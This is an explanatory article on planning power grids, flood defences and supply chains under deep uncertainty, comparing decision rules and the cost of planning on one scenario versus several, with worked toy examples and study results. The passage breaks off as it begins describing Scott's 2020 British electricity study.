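# Deciding under deep uncertainty with few scenarios: when a small ensemble of models is enough and when it is not

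## What does it mean to decide under deep uncertainty with few scenarios?

Planners of power grids, water supplies and fisheries commit money or set limits decades ahead. They seldom have trustworthy probabilities for the future conditions that will determine whether they chose well, and most of them make do with a computer model and a handful of scenarios. Australia's plan for its main electricity grid is a clear example because the planners published nearly every step.

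On 25 June 2026 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs that grid and plans its growth, published a path for it to 2050. In the scenario AEMO rates most likely, the path takes about $106 billion of investment, including about $6 billion for transmission lines (AEMO, 2026). The choice of path also affects approvals, because developers cannot take a large new line through approval until AEMO, or an equivalent state scheme, has listed it for action. According to AEMO's *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026), the planners tried more than 1,000 combinations of lines, power stations and storage, found the cheapest for each of three scenarios, and varied those three to make a shortlist of 34. They then worked out how much each of the 34 would save in each scenario, compared with a grid with no new lines beyond those already under way.

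The columns are Slower Growth, Step Change and Accelerated Transition. They differ in 18 parameters. Batteries in homes and businesses, for instance, reach 12, 35 or 60 gigawatts by 2050. AEMO consulted 25 energy-sector representatives on how likely the parameters were, and the resulting weights were 46% for Step Change and 27% for each of the others (AEMO, 2025). The planners ranked the 34 candidates by their weighted average benefit, looked at how much each would lose if the wrong scenario came about, and ran six side tests on particular assumptions. They chose the cheapest candidate and found no reason in the six tests to replace it.

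All three scenarios, however, assume that every government climate and energy target on the official list is met. AEMO cannot leave out a listed target. In July 2026 AEMC (2026), the commission that writes the market's rules, rejected a proposal to make AEMO model a scenario without the targets. It objected that AEMO would then have to judge how likely or feasible the targets were, and encouraged better sensitivity tests instead. The plan therefore considers missed targets only in a test where late construction delays some of the 2030 targets.

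### Risk, deep uncertainty, models and scenarios

Decision theorists use the term risk when the probabilities are known. An insurer with decades of claims for ordinary house fires faces risk because it can price a policy without knowing whose house will burn. *Deep uncertainty* exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of the outcomes.

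Whether a grid plan counts as a decision under deep uncertainty is open to dispute. AEMO assigned probabilities to its scenarios, but they summarise the opinions of 25 people, and the scenarios change between plans. The previous plan, from 2024, had a scenario called Green Energy Exports, which AEMO replaced after consultation persuaded it that the hydrogen assumptions were too optimistic. Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Scenario Culture*, doubted that such probabilities mean much. The electricity price will almost certainly not follow the exact path in any scenario, so a probability attached to that path is hard to interpret. Chris Dent and Stan Zachary, who co-wrote that paper, later viewed probabilities more favourably when they advised Britain's system operator on its network plan. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, judged that the possible futures of a grid are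 well enough understood, and the decisions limited enough, for planners to state probabilities openly and then vary them to see whether the choice changes. They thought the methods for deep uncertainty unnecessary there.

The two positions are compatible if each scenario stands for a neighbourhood of similar futures, in which case a weight of 46% can be meaningful. But somebody has to decide where each neighbourhood ends, and three scenarios may leave out many futures that lie between or outside them.

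A *model* is a set of rules that computes the outcome of an option in a given future, where an *option* is a course of action the decision-maker can choose. A *scenario* is one complete set of assumptions about the future, used as input to the model. Planners can have too few of either, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. AEMO uses five models, but each does a different job: forecasting demand, dealing with gas supply, choosing what to build, simulating the market by the hour or half-hour, and checking the engineering. They pass results to each other, so for testing the plan they amount to a single model. If its rules for when owners close coal plants are wrong, the results will contain the same mistake whether planners run three scenarios or 3,000. Five rival models run on one scenario might expose a bad rule, but they would not show how the plan fares if demand grows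 half as fast.

An *ensemble* is a set of scenarios, or of different models, evaluated together, and it always matters which of the two is meant. Scenarios added to a single model tend to be unusual, and Wheatcroft and colleagues pointed out that the gap between model and world can be particularly large in unusual scenarios.

In traditional planning, the planner makes one forecast of future conditions and then picks the option that does best under it. Lempert and Miro call this *predict-then-act* in their course *Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. They say that it works well when uncertainties are small, but can end in gridlock or surprises when they are deep. Alternatively, the planner can start from a proposed strategy, run it through many plausible futures and look for the ones where it fails. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support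 Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, describe the same shift, from acting on a forecast to asking "what if" across a wide range of scenarios. AEMO's procedure falls between these approaches. It optimises for each scenario as if the planner had perfect foresight, then tests how each path would do in the others.

### Four rules and one small table

A toy problem makes the differences between decision rules visible. A utility must decide how much capacity to build before it knows demand. Each unit of capacity costs 1. Each unit of demand that it fails to meet costs *p*. If it builds *x* and demand turns out to be *d*, the total cost is

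C(x, d) = x + p · max(d − x, 0).

In the three scenarios, demand is 60, 100 or 140, and the utility considers building a capacity of 60, 100 or 140. With *p* = 4, a shortage costs four times as much as the capacity that would have prevented it.

| Build | Cost if demand is 60 | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 140 | Expected cost, equal probabilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
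| 60 | 60 | 220 | 380 | 220 | 240 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 260 | 153.3 | 120 |
| 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 80 |

A predict-then-act planner who forecasts demand of 100 builds 100. This is the best possible choice if the forecast is right, but it costs 260 if demand turns out to be 140.

*Expected cost* is the average of an option's costs over the scenarios, each weighted by its probability. With equal probabilities, building 140 has the lowest expected cost, at 140. This result depends on the probability of the high-demand scenario and on *p*. Building 140 instead of 100 costs 40 more and saves 160 if demand is 140, so it is worthwhile only if that scenario's probability is above 25%. AEMO's 27% weight for its fastest scenario would just justify building 140, but a panel that settled on 24% would have reversed the choice. A disagreement about values can also change the result. If one party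 considers blackouts less harmful and lowers *p* to 2, building 100 is cheaper under equal probabilities.

*Regret* is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario. Building 100 has a regret of 40 if demand is 60, since building 60 would have cost 60 instead of 100. Its regret is zero if demand is 100 and 120 if demand is 140. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret over the scenarios is smallest. The largest regrets from building 60, 100 and 140 are 240, 120 and 80, so a planner who follows the rule builds 140. The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities. British grid planners, who call it "least worst regret", have used it to decide which reinforcements should go ahead. NESO, the National Energy System Operator, has applied it whenever a project was needed at its earliest possible date in at least one scenario.

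Dent and colleagues think the objectivity of minimax regret is an illusion, and the toy problem supports them. Suppose a salesman offers the utility a rented plant that costs 10 if demand is 60, but 400 if demand is 100 and 600 if it is 140. Nobody would take the offer, but because the plant costs so little when demand is 60, it raises the regret of every other option in that scenario. The largest regret of building 140 rises to 130 while that of building 100 stays at 120, so the rule switches from 140 to 100. This can't happen with expected cost, because the ranking of two options by expected cost never depends on a third.

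The choice of the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios also nearly determines the answer. If the rented plant is no longer an option and the utility can build any amount, minimax regret leads to 120, where the largest regret is 60. The 120 is a weighted average of the best choices for the two extreme scenarios, one quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 140, and the middle scenario has no influence on it. Dent and colleagues describe the same pattern in Britain's auctions for reserve capacity.

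AEMO tries to soften this by multiplying each regret by the weight of its scenario before looking for the largest. In a made-up case in AEMO's *ISP Methodology* (2025), with seven plans and four scenarios, the weighted regret rule and the weighted average rule favour different plans. One plan has the best weighted average benefit, $198 million. Another has $5 million less benefit, but its worst weighted regret is $7 million rather than $9 million. AEMO treats the $5 million as the price of protection and judges whether it is worth paying by how cautious it thinks consumers are. Dent and colleagues object that they can find no theory of probability that leads to this rule. An extreme scenario still determines the result until its weight is small enough, and then it has no effect.

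*Satisficing* means choosing the option that meets set requirements in as many scenarios as possible, rather than the one with the best average. If the utility's owners can bear a bill of at most 150, building 140 meets the requirement in all three scenarios, 100 in two and 60 in one. If they can bear at most 120, building 100 still meets it in two and 60 in one, but building 140 fails in all three.

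An option is *robust* if it performs acceptably across a wide range of scenarios. Schlumberger and colleagues note the two common ways of judging this, which are counting the scenarios in which an option satisfies its conditions and comparing regrets. A *robustness ranking* orders the options from most to least robust under a stated measure. Changing the measure can change the ranking. With the same costs and the same three scenarios, building 140 comes first under minimax regret and last under satisficing with a limit of 120.

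### Why planners stop at three or four

The most obvious reason for using few scenarios is computing time. For each path, AEMO has to optimise power stations and storage out to 2050 again, and a second model checks the result by the hour or half-hour. AEMO says the complexity and time of re-optimising may limit the breadth of its sensitivity tests. It may keep the transmission lines fixed when an assumption changes, test only the highest-ranked candidates, or apply a test only to the most likely scenario. Britain's operator, NESO, has similarly called scenarios "pragmatic", a balance between a wide range of views of the future and the detailed analysis that a transmission network requires. The limit depends partly on method and money, since a German study has run 11,000 scenarios. Still, Schlumberger and colleagues, who surveyed the field and catalogued 16 software tools for it, found that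 the tools have persistent trouble with large problems.

People can also follow only so many scenarios. Someone must explain the results to ministers, regulators and the public, and Wheatcroft and colleagues report that guides often recommend a maximum of three to five scenarios to avoid overcomplication and confusion. They also give a better reason, which is that an analyst with a few scenarios can think each one through and keep it consistent. For example, a scenario in which a green-minded government wins the next election should include both its carbon tax and its subsidies for renewables, and this is far easier to ensure in four scenarios than in four thousand random draws.

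Scenario sets are also small out of habit. Planners often take two big unknowns, draw them as axes and write a story for each corner. Lempert and Miro use climate and the economy, with a "green and growing" future in one corner and "The Big Ugly" in the opposite one. This method yields four scenarios no matter how many unknowns the problem has. Climate science has used similarly small sets. Wheatcroft and colleagues list three emissions scenarios in a 1988 study, six from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1992 and the panel's four concentration pathways in 2014.

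National Grid, which drew up Britain's energy scenarios at the time, refused to attach probabilities to them. One of its managers said in 2014 that they "collectively define an envelope within which the true future lies". That is a strong claim for a handful of storylines, and the way planners draw them up does not guarantee it. British practice is now moving towards even fewer scenarios. NESO is replacing its range with a single strategic pathway for the nearer term and keeping a range only for the more distant future. It concedes that least worst regret may no longer be the right tool, since the method works by comparing options across several scenarios.

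Besides convenience, people give four arguments for using few scenarios. Some hold that uncertainties compound along the chain of assumptions, so extra scenarios only widen a range that is already too wide to guide anyone. Others say that a planner with only a few options needs only enough scenarios to tell those options apart. Others argue that the uncertainties are correlated, so a few well-chosen scenarios cover most of the combinations that could occur. Finally, some modellers observe that many different plans cost only slightly more than the cheapest, and conclude that a planner can run a single scenario and choose among those plans.

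## What does planning on a single scenario cost?

How much weight to give those four arguments depends partly on how much a planner loses by planning on one scenario when several could happen. Operations researchers, who study the mathematics of planning, have a standard way to measure this loss. In recent tests, planning on one scenario sometimes cost nothing extra and at worst cost 24 times as much as necessary.

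### Why the plan for the average future is not the best on average

Take the toy utility again, with demands of 60, 100 and 140 equally likely. When a unit of unmet demand costs twice as much as a unit of capacity (*p* = 2), building 100, the average demand, costs 126.7 on average, while building either 60 or 140 costs 140. A planner who looks only at the middle scenario therefore makes the best choice. With *p* = 4, that planner still builds 100, because the best capacity for the middle scenario hasn't changed, but building 140 now costs less on average (140 against 153.3).

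The error comes from averaging demand before calculating the cost. With *p* = 4, building 100 costs 100 in the middle scenario. The cost rises by 160 when demand is 140 but does not fall when demand is 60, so the average cost is 53.3 higher than the cost at average demand. *Jensen's inequality* is the general rule that when a cost bends upwards as the uncertain quantity changes, the average of the costs is at least as high as the cost at the average.

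The middle scenario can mislead planners because it understates the cost of building 100, the option that fits it exactly, but not the cost of building 60 or 140. If it understated every option by the same amount, the cheapest option would stay the cheapest. A utility with 140 never runs short, and one with 60 pays the same penalty for every further unit of demand, so in both cases cost follows a straight line as demand rises. At *p* = 2, the understatement for building 100 is 26.7, which is less than the 40 by which it beats building 140 in the middle scenario. At *p* = 4, the understatement is more than 40, so building 140 is cheaper.

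Two measures follow from this. The *value of the stochastic solution* (VSS) is the expected saving from planning on all scenarios instead of on one average scenario. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the further saving if the planner always learned the scenario before deciding. With E for the probability-weighted average over the scenarios, and x̄ for the option that costs least at average demand:

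VSS = E[C(x̄, d)] − minₓ E[C(x, d)]

EVPI = minₓ E[C(x, d)] − E[minₓ C(x, d)]

With *p* = 4 the VSS is 153.3 − 140 = 13.3. A utility with perfect foresight would build exactly 60, 100 or 140 and pay 100 on average, so the EVPI is 140 − 100 = 40. The planner could save the 13.3 using information already available, but saving the further 40 would require a perfect forecast. Birge (1982) named the VSS in *The value of the stochastic solution in stochastic linear programs*.

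The VSS and the value of perfect information do not always rise and fall together. With *p* = 2, the VSS is zero but perfect information is still worth 26.7. The lecture course *IE 495* includes a standard classroom example in which a farmer divides land among three crops without knowing whether yields will be 20% below average, average or 20% above. The best plan earns 108,390 on average. Perfect foresight would add 7,016, but planning for average yields lowers the average profit by only 1,150, about 1%. The farmer loses so little partly because he can buy or sell crops after the harvest, which makes up for most of a bad guess.

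### When one scenario loses nothing

Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) identified a class of problems in which a planner can ignore the spread of the uncertainty. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* showed that the best first move in such a problem is the same as if every uncertain quantity were set to its mean, a property called *certainty equivalence*. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, list the conditions it requires. The loss must be quadratic, so that missing a target by two units is four times as bad as missing it by one. The system must respond linearly to the planner's decisions and to its own past. The random shocks must be additive and normally distributed with mean zero.

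A one-period case shows why this works. If the cost of building *x* when demand is *d* were (x − d)², the expected cost would be

E[(x − d)²] = (x − mean of d)² + variance of d.

The utility can bring the first term to zero by building for the mean, but for demands of 60, 100 and 140 the variance is about 1,067 whatever it builds. Uncertainty therefore raises the expected loss without changing the best decision. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, confirms this numerically for a problem with many periods. As the noise grows from zero to a large value, the best decision rule stays the same while the expected loss rises with the square of the noise.

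Theil's result has two limits in practice. It assumes a quadratic cost, which treats a surplus of 40 as just as bad as a shortage of 40, although a shortage that causes blackouts is worse than an equal surplus. It also covers only the first move, so the planner has to forecast and plan again before the next one.

Planning on the average scenario alone also loses nothing if the cost of each option x is a straight-line function of the uncertain quantity d, say a(x) + b(x) · d, because the average cost then equals the cost at the average d. For example, if a power station burns a fixed amount of gas whatever the price, its average fuel bill is the bill at the average price. If the owner can switch to another fuel when gas is expensive, the bill rises more slowly at high gas prices. The average scenario then overstates the station's average cost, so a planner who uses only that scenario will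 undervalue the flexible station. For linear programmes, the type of optimisation behind many planning models, *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives conditions under which planning on the mean is exactly right, and bounds on the costs when it is not.

Planning on a single scenario is safe in a third case, when both the losses and the forecast are symmetric, which is why the toy planner did well with *p* = 2. With that penalty, the cost x + 2 · max(d − x, 0) equals d + |x − d|, which is demand plus the size of the miss in either direction. The median gives the smallest average miss, and for 60, 100 and 140 it equals the mean, 100. If the high scenario were 200 instead, the mean would be 120 and the median still 100. A utility that built for the mean would then pay 173.3 on average, compared with 166.7 if it built 100.

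For another penalty *p*, the utility should keep adding capacity as long as the chance of needing the next unit is above 1/*p*, which is one in four when *p* = 4. One scenario could still produce the right plan, but it would have to be a high-demand scenario, and the planner needs to know the spread of demand to choose how high.

The last case where planning on a single scenario is safe is choosing which switches to open or close in an electricity network. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (Cavellucci and Usberti, 2026) did this for 12 local networks, the largest with 10,561 nodes, to minimize the power lost in the wires. It used three scenarios, with all loads at 70%, 100% or 130% of normal. Losses rise with the square of the load, so the average scenario understates them, but by about 4% for every layout, which hardly changes the ranking of layouts.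 In seven networks, the plan for the average load was identical to the plan for all three scenarios. In the other five, the difference in losses was at most 0.04%. Cavellucci and Usberti conclude that uncertainty affects the layout only if the scenarios shift load from place to place.

### Demand that comes in blocks and floods that come rarely

Data centres are hard to plan for because many proposed projects may never be built, and a power line takes longer to build than the data centre it serves. Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, tested how a grid planner should strengthen lines before knowing which projects will go ahead. They used a simplified 21-node model of the US Mid-Atlantic grid, with seven proposed data centres of 3,000 megawatts each. Each project had a 10%, 30%, 50% or 80% chance of going ahead,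 and they repeated the planning for 397 sets of these probabilities.

One plan minimised expected cost over the possible combinations of projects. Each of the others assumed a single scenario, either that all seven projects go ahead or that only those whose probability reaches some threshold do. The threshold imitates the way utilities screen out speculative requests. Dong and colleagues priced unserved demand at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The results are averages in millions of dollars a year.

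| Plan | Investment | Expected total cost, planner has the right probabilities | Expected total cost, planner has wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh the combinations | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
| Assume all seven projects | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Assume projects with a chance of 30% or more | 28.3 | 72.7 | 217.5 |
| Assume projects with a chance of 50% or more | 16.5 | 219.7 | 446.6 |
| Assume projects with a chance of 80% or more | 7.6 | 499.1 | 701.4 |

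When the probabilities are right, the multi-scenario plan must rank first because it minimises the cost that the table reports, so only the size of the gaps is informative. Planning as if every project goes ahead costs 40% more than necessary. Screening costs between 2 and 16 times as much as the multi-scenario plan.

Planning on a single scenario is costly partly because demand is lumpy. A 3,000-megawatt project with a 50% chance of going ahead has an average load of 1,500 megawatts, but that load will never occur. Screening out unlikely projects avoids planning for the average, but it treats a 10% chance as zero. This can be expensive because the penalty for building too little is much larger than the penalty for building too much. In one setting, five projects have an 80% chance of going ahead and two have a 10% chance. A planner who leaves out the two unlikely ones invests $3.3 million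 a year, compared with $18.5 million for the multi-scenario plan. If the five go ahead together with one of the omitted pair, the screened grid fails to deliver about 121,000 megawatt-hours a year, a loss of $1.2 billion, or about eighty times the planner's annual savings.

Dong and colleagues also raised the price of unserved energy and found that the multi-scenario plan then approached the plan for all seven projects. When shortages are expensive enough, planning on a single pessimistic scenario is nearly as good as planning on the full set. But choosing that scenario takes some care. On a second network, with 24 nodes and smaller projects, the worst combination for the robust plan was not the one where all the projects went ahead, because flows on a grid can offset each other.

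Floods are lopsided in the same way, and the average is even less useful. In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026) planned flood walls for hospitals and nursing homes in Texas. They used 27 storms, based on tropical cyclones from 1993 to 2018 with heavier future rainfall, and treated them as equally likely. Of 3,752 facilities, 122 flood in at least one storm. If the water rises above a facility's wall, the facility closes and all its patients have to leave. The comparison plan uses the average flood depth at each site instead of the 27 separate depths.

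The multi-scenario plan has an expected loss of about $556 million per storm with a $50 million budget for walls, $202 million with a $300 million budget, and $10 million with a $600 million budget. The plan for average depths has an expected loss of about $766 million at all three budgets, so the VSS is 27%, 74% and 99% of that loss. The constant $766 million suggests that the average-depth plan finds nothing more worth building before it has spent even $50 million. For example, a nursing home that floods to ten feet in one storm out of 27 and stays dry in the others has an average depth of under five inches, and a wall built for five inches does almost nothing in the storm that floods it.

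A single scenario could also have worked here if it combined the deepest flood at each facility. Protecting against those depths costs about $619 million and removes all the losses, but the planner has to go through all 27 storms to find them.

### Schedules that nobody revises

The largest gap comes from power planning in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. *Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three plans for 2025 to 2050 on the same 200 simulated futures, which vary in electricity demand and river flow. Under the multi-scenario plan, the planner chooses each year's investment after observing that year's demand and river flow. Under the single-scenario plan, the planner fixes the whole investment schedule in advance, based on central demand and expected river flow. The operator can still run the power stations differently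 and retire old ones, but orders no new capacity beyond the schedule. The third plan assumes perfect foresight.

In Ethiopia, the expected cost is $378 billion for the single-scenario plan and $15.7 billion for the multi-scenario plan, so the value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is $362 billion. In Zimbabwe, the figures are $90 billion and $9.8 billion, a VSS of $80 billion. Perfect information would be worth only another $1.5 billion and $1.0 billion, respectively. The single-scenario plan is cheaper to build and run, but only because it builds too little. In Ethiopia, it leaves 78 terawatt-hours of demand unserved, almost as much as the country is expected to use in all of 2050.

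These sums depend heavily on the price assigned to a shortage, as Abate and colleagues warn. They used $10,000 per megawatt-hour. At $5,000 the Ethiopian VSS halves to about $179 billion, and at $20,000 it doubles. But the multi-scenario plan still comes out ahead at much lower prices. Before counting shortages, it costs about $3.4 billion more in Ethiopia and $0.8 billion more in Zimbabwe. Based on the published totals, that extra spending pays for itself in both countries once a megawatt-hour of shortage costs more than roughly $100, a hundredth of the price in the study.

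The fixed schedule is a more serious problem for the comparison, because no utility would keep to a 2025 plan through two decades of blackouts. The single-scenario plan also has no reserve margin, the spare capacity that engineers usually add to a forecast. The comparison changes both the number of scenarios and the freedom to revise, and Abate and colleagues attribute most of the gain to revision. The comparison does not include a planner who uses one central scenario and reworks it every year, as Theil's result assumes. Such a planner would probably avoid much of the loss, but not all of it, since a new hydropower dam takes five years to build in the model. A later section covers plans designed for revision.

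When decisions are hard to undo, planning on a single scenario does more harm over a longer horizon. *Modular and Mobile Capacity Planning for Hyperconnected Supply Chain Networks* (2026), a study of where to place production capacity, found that the value of multi-scenario planning grew when the horizon went from three periods to six, and also grew as demand became more volatile.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

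All of these figures depend on probabilities, which planners under deep uncertainty lack. This objection is right about the exact numbers, because a VSS depends on the scenario weights as well as on the plan. In the toy problem with *p* = 4, the saving of 13.3 from building 140 instead of 100 disappears if the probability of high demand is only 25%, and at 10% building 140 costs the utility 24 more than building 100.

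Often, though, the planner only needs to judge which side of a threshold the weights fall on. In the data-centre example, leaving out the two unlikely projects saves $15.2 million a year. If the five likely projects go ahead with one particular omitted project, the extra shortage costs about $1.16 billion. Considering that combination alone, leaving the projects out is worthwhile only if the combination's probability is below about 1.3%. People who cannot agree whether it is 5% or 30% can still agree to build the stronger lines. The decision is harder for the toy utility because its 25% threshold lies in the middle of the range that reasonable people might dispute.

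Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong probabilities. They scored each plan made under one of their 397 sets of probabilities against every other set, 157,212 combinations in all. This is a large-scale version of Dent and colleagues' advice to state the probabilities and then vary them. The multi-scenario plan's average cost rises from 31.1 to 37.2 (last column of the table), but it is still lower than that of the plan that assumes all seven projects, and the multi-scenario plan is better in 82% of the combinations. Even when the planner is wrong about at least one project by more than 50 percentage points, the multi-scenario plan costs 38.5 on average, against 43.6 for the plan that assumes all seven. However, it leaves some demand unserved, which the plan for all seven projects never does.

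The test is easier on the multi-scenario plan than real ignorance would be. For every case in which the planner believes set A and the truth is set B, there is another with the two reversed, so optimistic and pessimistic errors balance exactly. Real forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction. The model also treats the projects as independent, whereas an industry slump could stop all seven at once. Until someone tests correlated projects, which Dong and colleagues leave for later work, their result shows that a multi-scenario plan can survive scattered errors in its probabilities, but not whether it can survive a shared one.

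Hansen and Sargent study the same problem in theory. Their decision-maker distrusts the model and refuses to put probabilities on the alternatives. They keep the conditions for certainty equivalence, but let the model be wrong, within a limit, in whatever way hurts the decision-maker most. The decision-maker can optimise as if the future were a single known path, but that path is shifted from the average towards the worst case. The amount of noise in the system also affects the decision, which it does not in the ordinary version. Such a planner can still work from one scenario, but only after considering how the model might be wrong and which errors would do the most damage.

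## Does compounding uncertainty make extra scenarios pointless or necessary?

Flood damage in one town in 2060 depends on how the world economy grows, how much it emits, how the climate responds, how regional weather changes and how the local river behaves. Each step depends on the one before and adds its own uncertainty. Wilby and Dessai (2010), in *Robust adaptation to climate change*, drew this chain as a cascade. According to a Climate Lab Book blog post about the drawing, *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, the resulting range may look overwhelming at first sight.

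A planner who faces such a range could defend stopping at a handful of scenarios in two ways. The *false-precision argument* is that factors left out of the model matter more in the distant future than those in it, so another thousand runs would make the statistics look more exact without covering the missing factors. The *first-step argument* is that only today's commitment has to be right, because the planner can revise later ones.

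*The Limitations of Scenarios in an Uncertain World* (2023), an essay on Philippe Silberzahn's website, makes a version of the false-precision argument, holding that the number of variables is infinite, that prediction is impossible and that no scientific method will ever change this. But this is an objection to scenario planning in general, and it applies as much to three scenarios as to 3,000. Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, object to the size of models. Each added parameter enlarges the space of possible combinations, and highly detailed models often take too much computation to run across that space. They warn that a model whose uncertainty goes unexplored gives spuriously accurate estimates, so on their account running too few scenarios is a cause of false precision. The economist Robin Hanson recommends a modest number of simple scenarios in *Rah Simple Scenarios*, on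 Overcoming Bias, but his reason is that simple scenarios are easier to analyse.

Holt (1960) made an earlier version of the first-step argument in *Forecasting Requirements from the Business Standpoint*, writing that a future value "need not be forecast" if it does not interact with the current decision. He credited the idea to Franco Modigliani and Kalman Cohen. Under Holt's rule, a future value is also relevant if today's action affects a later action that depends on it.

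### What compounding does to a range

How fast uncertainty grows along a chain depends on how the links combine. Suppose a result depends on five independent factors, each with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical miss) of 20% of its average. If the result is the average of five equal parts, its standard deviation is

20% / √5 ≈ 9%.

A high value in one part tends to offset a low value in another, and each part counts for only a fifth of the total. If the result is the product of the five factors, its standard deviation is

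√((1 + 0.2²)⁵ − 1) = √(1.04⁵ − 1) ≈ 47%.

In a product, every factor scales the whole result. If all five factors come out 20% high, the product is about 2.5 times its central value, and if all five come out 20% low, it is about a third. An energy demand estimate that multiplies population by income per head, energy use per unit of income and so on behaves like this product, while the total demand of five similar towns behaves like an average.

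Suppose the toy utility faces an average demand of 100 and *p* = 4, so that the one-in-four rule applies again. If demand is an average of five parts, the utility should build about 106. If demand is a product of five factors, with the skewed (lognormal) shape that such products approach, it should build about 122. Building 100 regardless would cost about 3 more than necessary in the first case and about 7 more in the second. The wide range is therefore useful, because it means the utility should build more.

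The same arithmetic supports part of the false-precision argument. Suppose the real result is the product of ten factors, but the model includes only five of them. The true standard deviation is then about 69%, while the model's is about 47%. Going from 100 random runs to 10,000 cuts the sampling error of the model's average from about 4.7% to 0.5%, but the model's spread stays at 47%, so treating the 0.5% as the uncertainty about the future would be a serious mistake.

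A planner does not have to predict the total cost to choose well. If a recession or a war adds the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 500, to the utility's bill whatever it builds, the bill becomes almost unpredictable, but the ranking of the options stays the same. Factors missing from the model matter to the choice only if they affect some options more than others, for example by changing demand or the cost of a shortage. Changing the number of runs of the same model won't reveal these factors.

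### The emptying centre

Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, use compounding to argue for exploring scenarios more widely. The models they discuss calculate which power stations, fuels and networks a country should build or use over several decades. Planners usually give each uncertain input a low, a central and a high value. With N independent inputs there are 3^N combinations, so five inputs give 243 and fifteen give more than 14 million.

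Most of these combinations lie far from the central one. If each input's low, central and high values are 0, 0.5 and 1, an input is 0.5 away from its central value in two out of three cases, so its squared distance averages 1/6. Squared distances add across independent inputs, so with N inputs the typical distance from the central scenario is √(N/6). For 100 inputs this is 4.08, the mean distance that Elder and colleagues report, while the corners, where every input is at its low or high value, are 5 away. Nearly all the scenarios are therefore about four-fifths as far from the central scenario as the corners are, and very few are near it.

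Extreme values also become more likely as inputs are added. If the inputs follow normal distributions, each has about a 4.6% chance of landing more than two standard deviations from its average. With 15 inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will. Elder and colleagues cite solar power as an example of how much one surprise can matter. It was largely absent from energy models' projections at the turn of the century and is now central to planning.

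| Independent factors | Three-level scenarios | Typical distance from the centre | Chance that at least one factor lands beyond two standard deviations | Spread of an average of equal parts | Spread of a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.91 | 21% | 9% | 47% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1.29 | 37% | 6% | 69% |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 1.58 | 50% | 5% | 89% |

The last two columns, which again assume factors uncertain by 20%, show the limits of the geometric argument. As factors are added, the scenarios move away from the centre, but an equally weighted average of the factors moves closer to its central value. The central scenario is a poor guide only if the result multiplies the factors or if one extreme value is enough to upset the plan. Elder and colleagues call their example highly simplified and accept that many uncertainties are bounded, correlated (a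 later section covers correlation) or unimportant to the model's results.

A planner also does not need all 14 million combinations to estimate an average. The average of a random sample of 100 has a typical error of a tenth of the standard deviation, however many factors there are. Small samples are worse at finding rare failures. If a plan fails in 1% of futures, 100 random runs have a 37% chance of missing every failure.

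Side tests that change one assumption at a time are worse still, because they never leave the ball that just fits inside the cube of possible combinations. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three factors, 16% with five and 0.25% with ten. Puy and Saltelli use this shrinking share to show how quickly the corners come to hold most of the cube's volume.

### Explanations instead of projections

Elder and colleagues praise a 2018 study by Nestor Sepulveda and co-authors that ran 912 scenarios over seven groups of inputs, with extreme but plausible values for each. In all of them, low-carbon power that is available on demand reduced the cost of a clean grid. But Elder and colleagues do not conclude that planners should simply run as many scenarios as they can. They warn that several hundred runs can look exhaustive when they are not, because the most influential uncertainties may be ones that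 nobody can express as an input.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. A visitor enters a room, presses a red button several times and sees that each press adds one to the number on a screen. On the way out, the visitor notices other rooms with buttons. The experimenters say that they will press the first button five to seven times and may press the others too. The visitor knows what the first button does but can't say what the final number will be.

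Elder and colleagues therefore want modellers to offer explanations that other people can test without the model. Their example is a 2025 study by Cano Renteria, Schwartz and Jenkins, which found that new nuclear plants with heat storage reduced the need for batteries. Such a plant can store heat while cheap solar power supplies the grid at midday, then use an oversized turbine to produce more power in busy hours, so the grid needs fewer batteries to move solar power to the evening. An engineer can check this reasoning without trusting the model's forecast for 2050. Before publishing such an explanation, modellers should try to prove that the result comes from a bug, their data or the way they represented the system. They should also ask whether it has another explanation or is an artefact with no real-world mechanism.

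A few well-understood runs can reveal a mechanism, which gives some support to small ensembles. Elder and colleagues commend a 2012 British study by Will Usher and Neil Strachan that could model only nine futures. It found that short-lived equipment on the demand side helps a country adapt when its energy supply changes. Elder and colleagues consider this finding as useful now as it was then, but they think more scenarios would probably have produced deeper or more robust findings.

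The proposal has a practical gap, because explaining why the utility needs spare capacity does not determine whether it should build 106 or 122, and somebody has to choose. Elder and colleagues say that their principles may not suit decision-makers who need a straightforward recommendation quickly. They know of no study, including their own, that has followed all three principles, which are to explore the uncertainties, question the model and communicate the limits.

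### When uncertainties interact

Scott (2020), in *Long-term uncertainty in electricity market modelling, policy, and planning*, measured how compounding uncertainty affects an investment plan. Scott used a model to select which power stations, wind and solar farms and batteries to build in a simplified version of the British power system. Electricity demand, the gas price, the carbon price and the cost of building renewables and storage were uncertain. Each had three possible values, which gave 81 scenarios.

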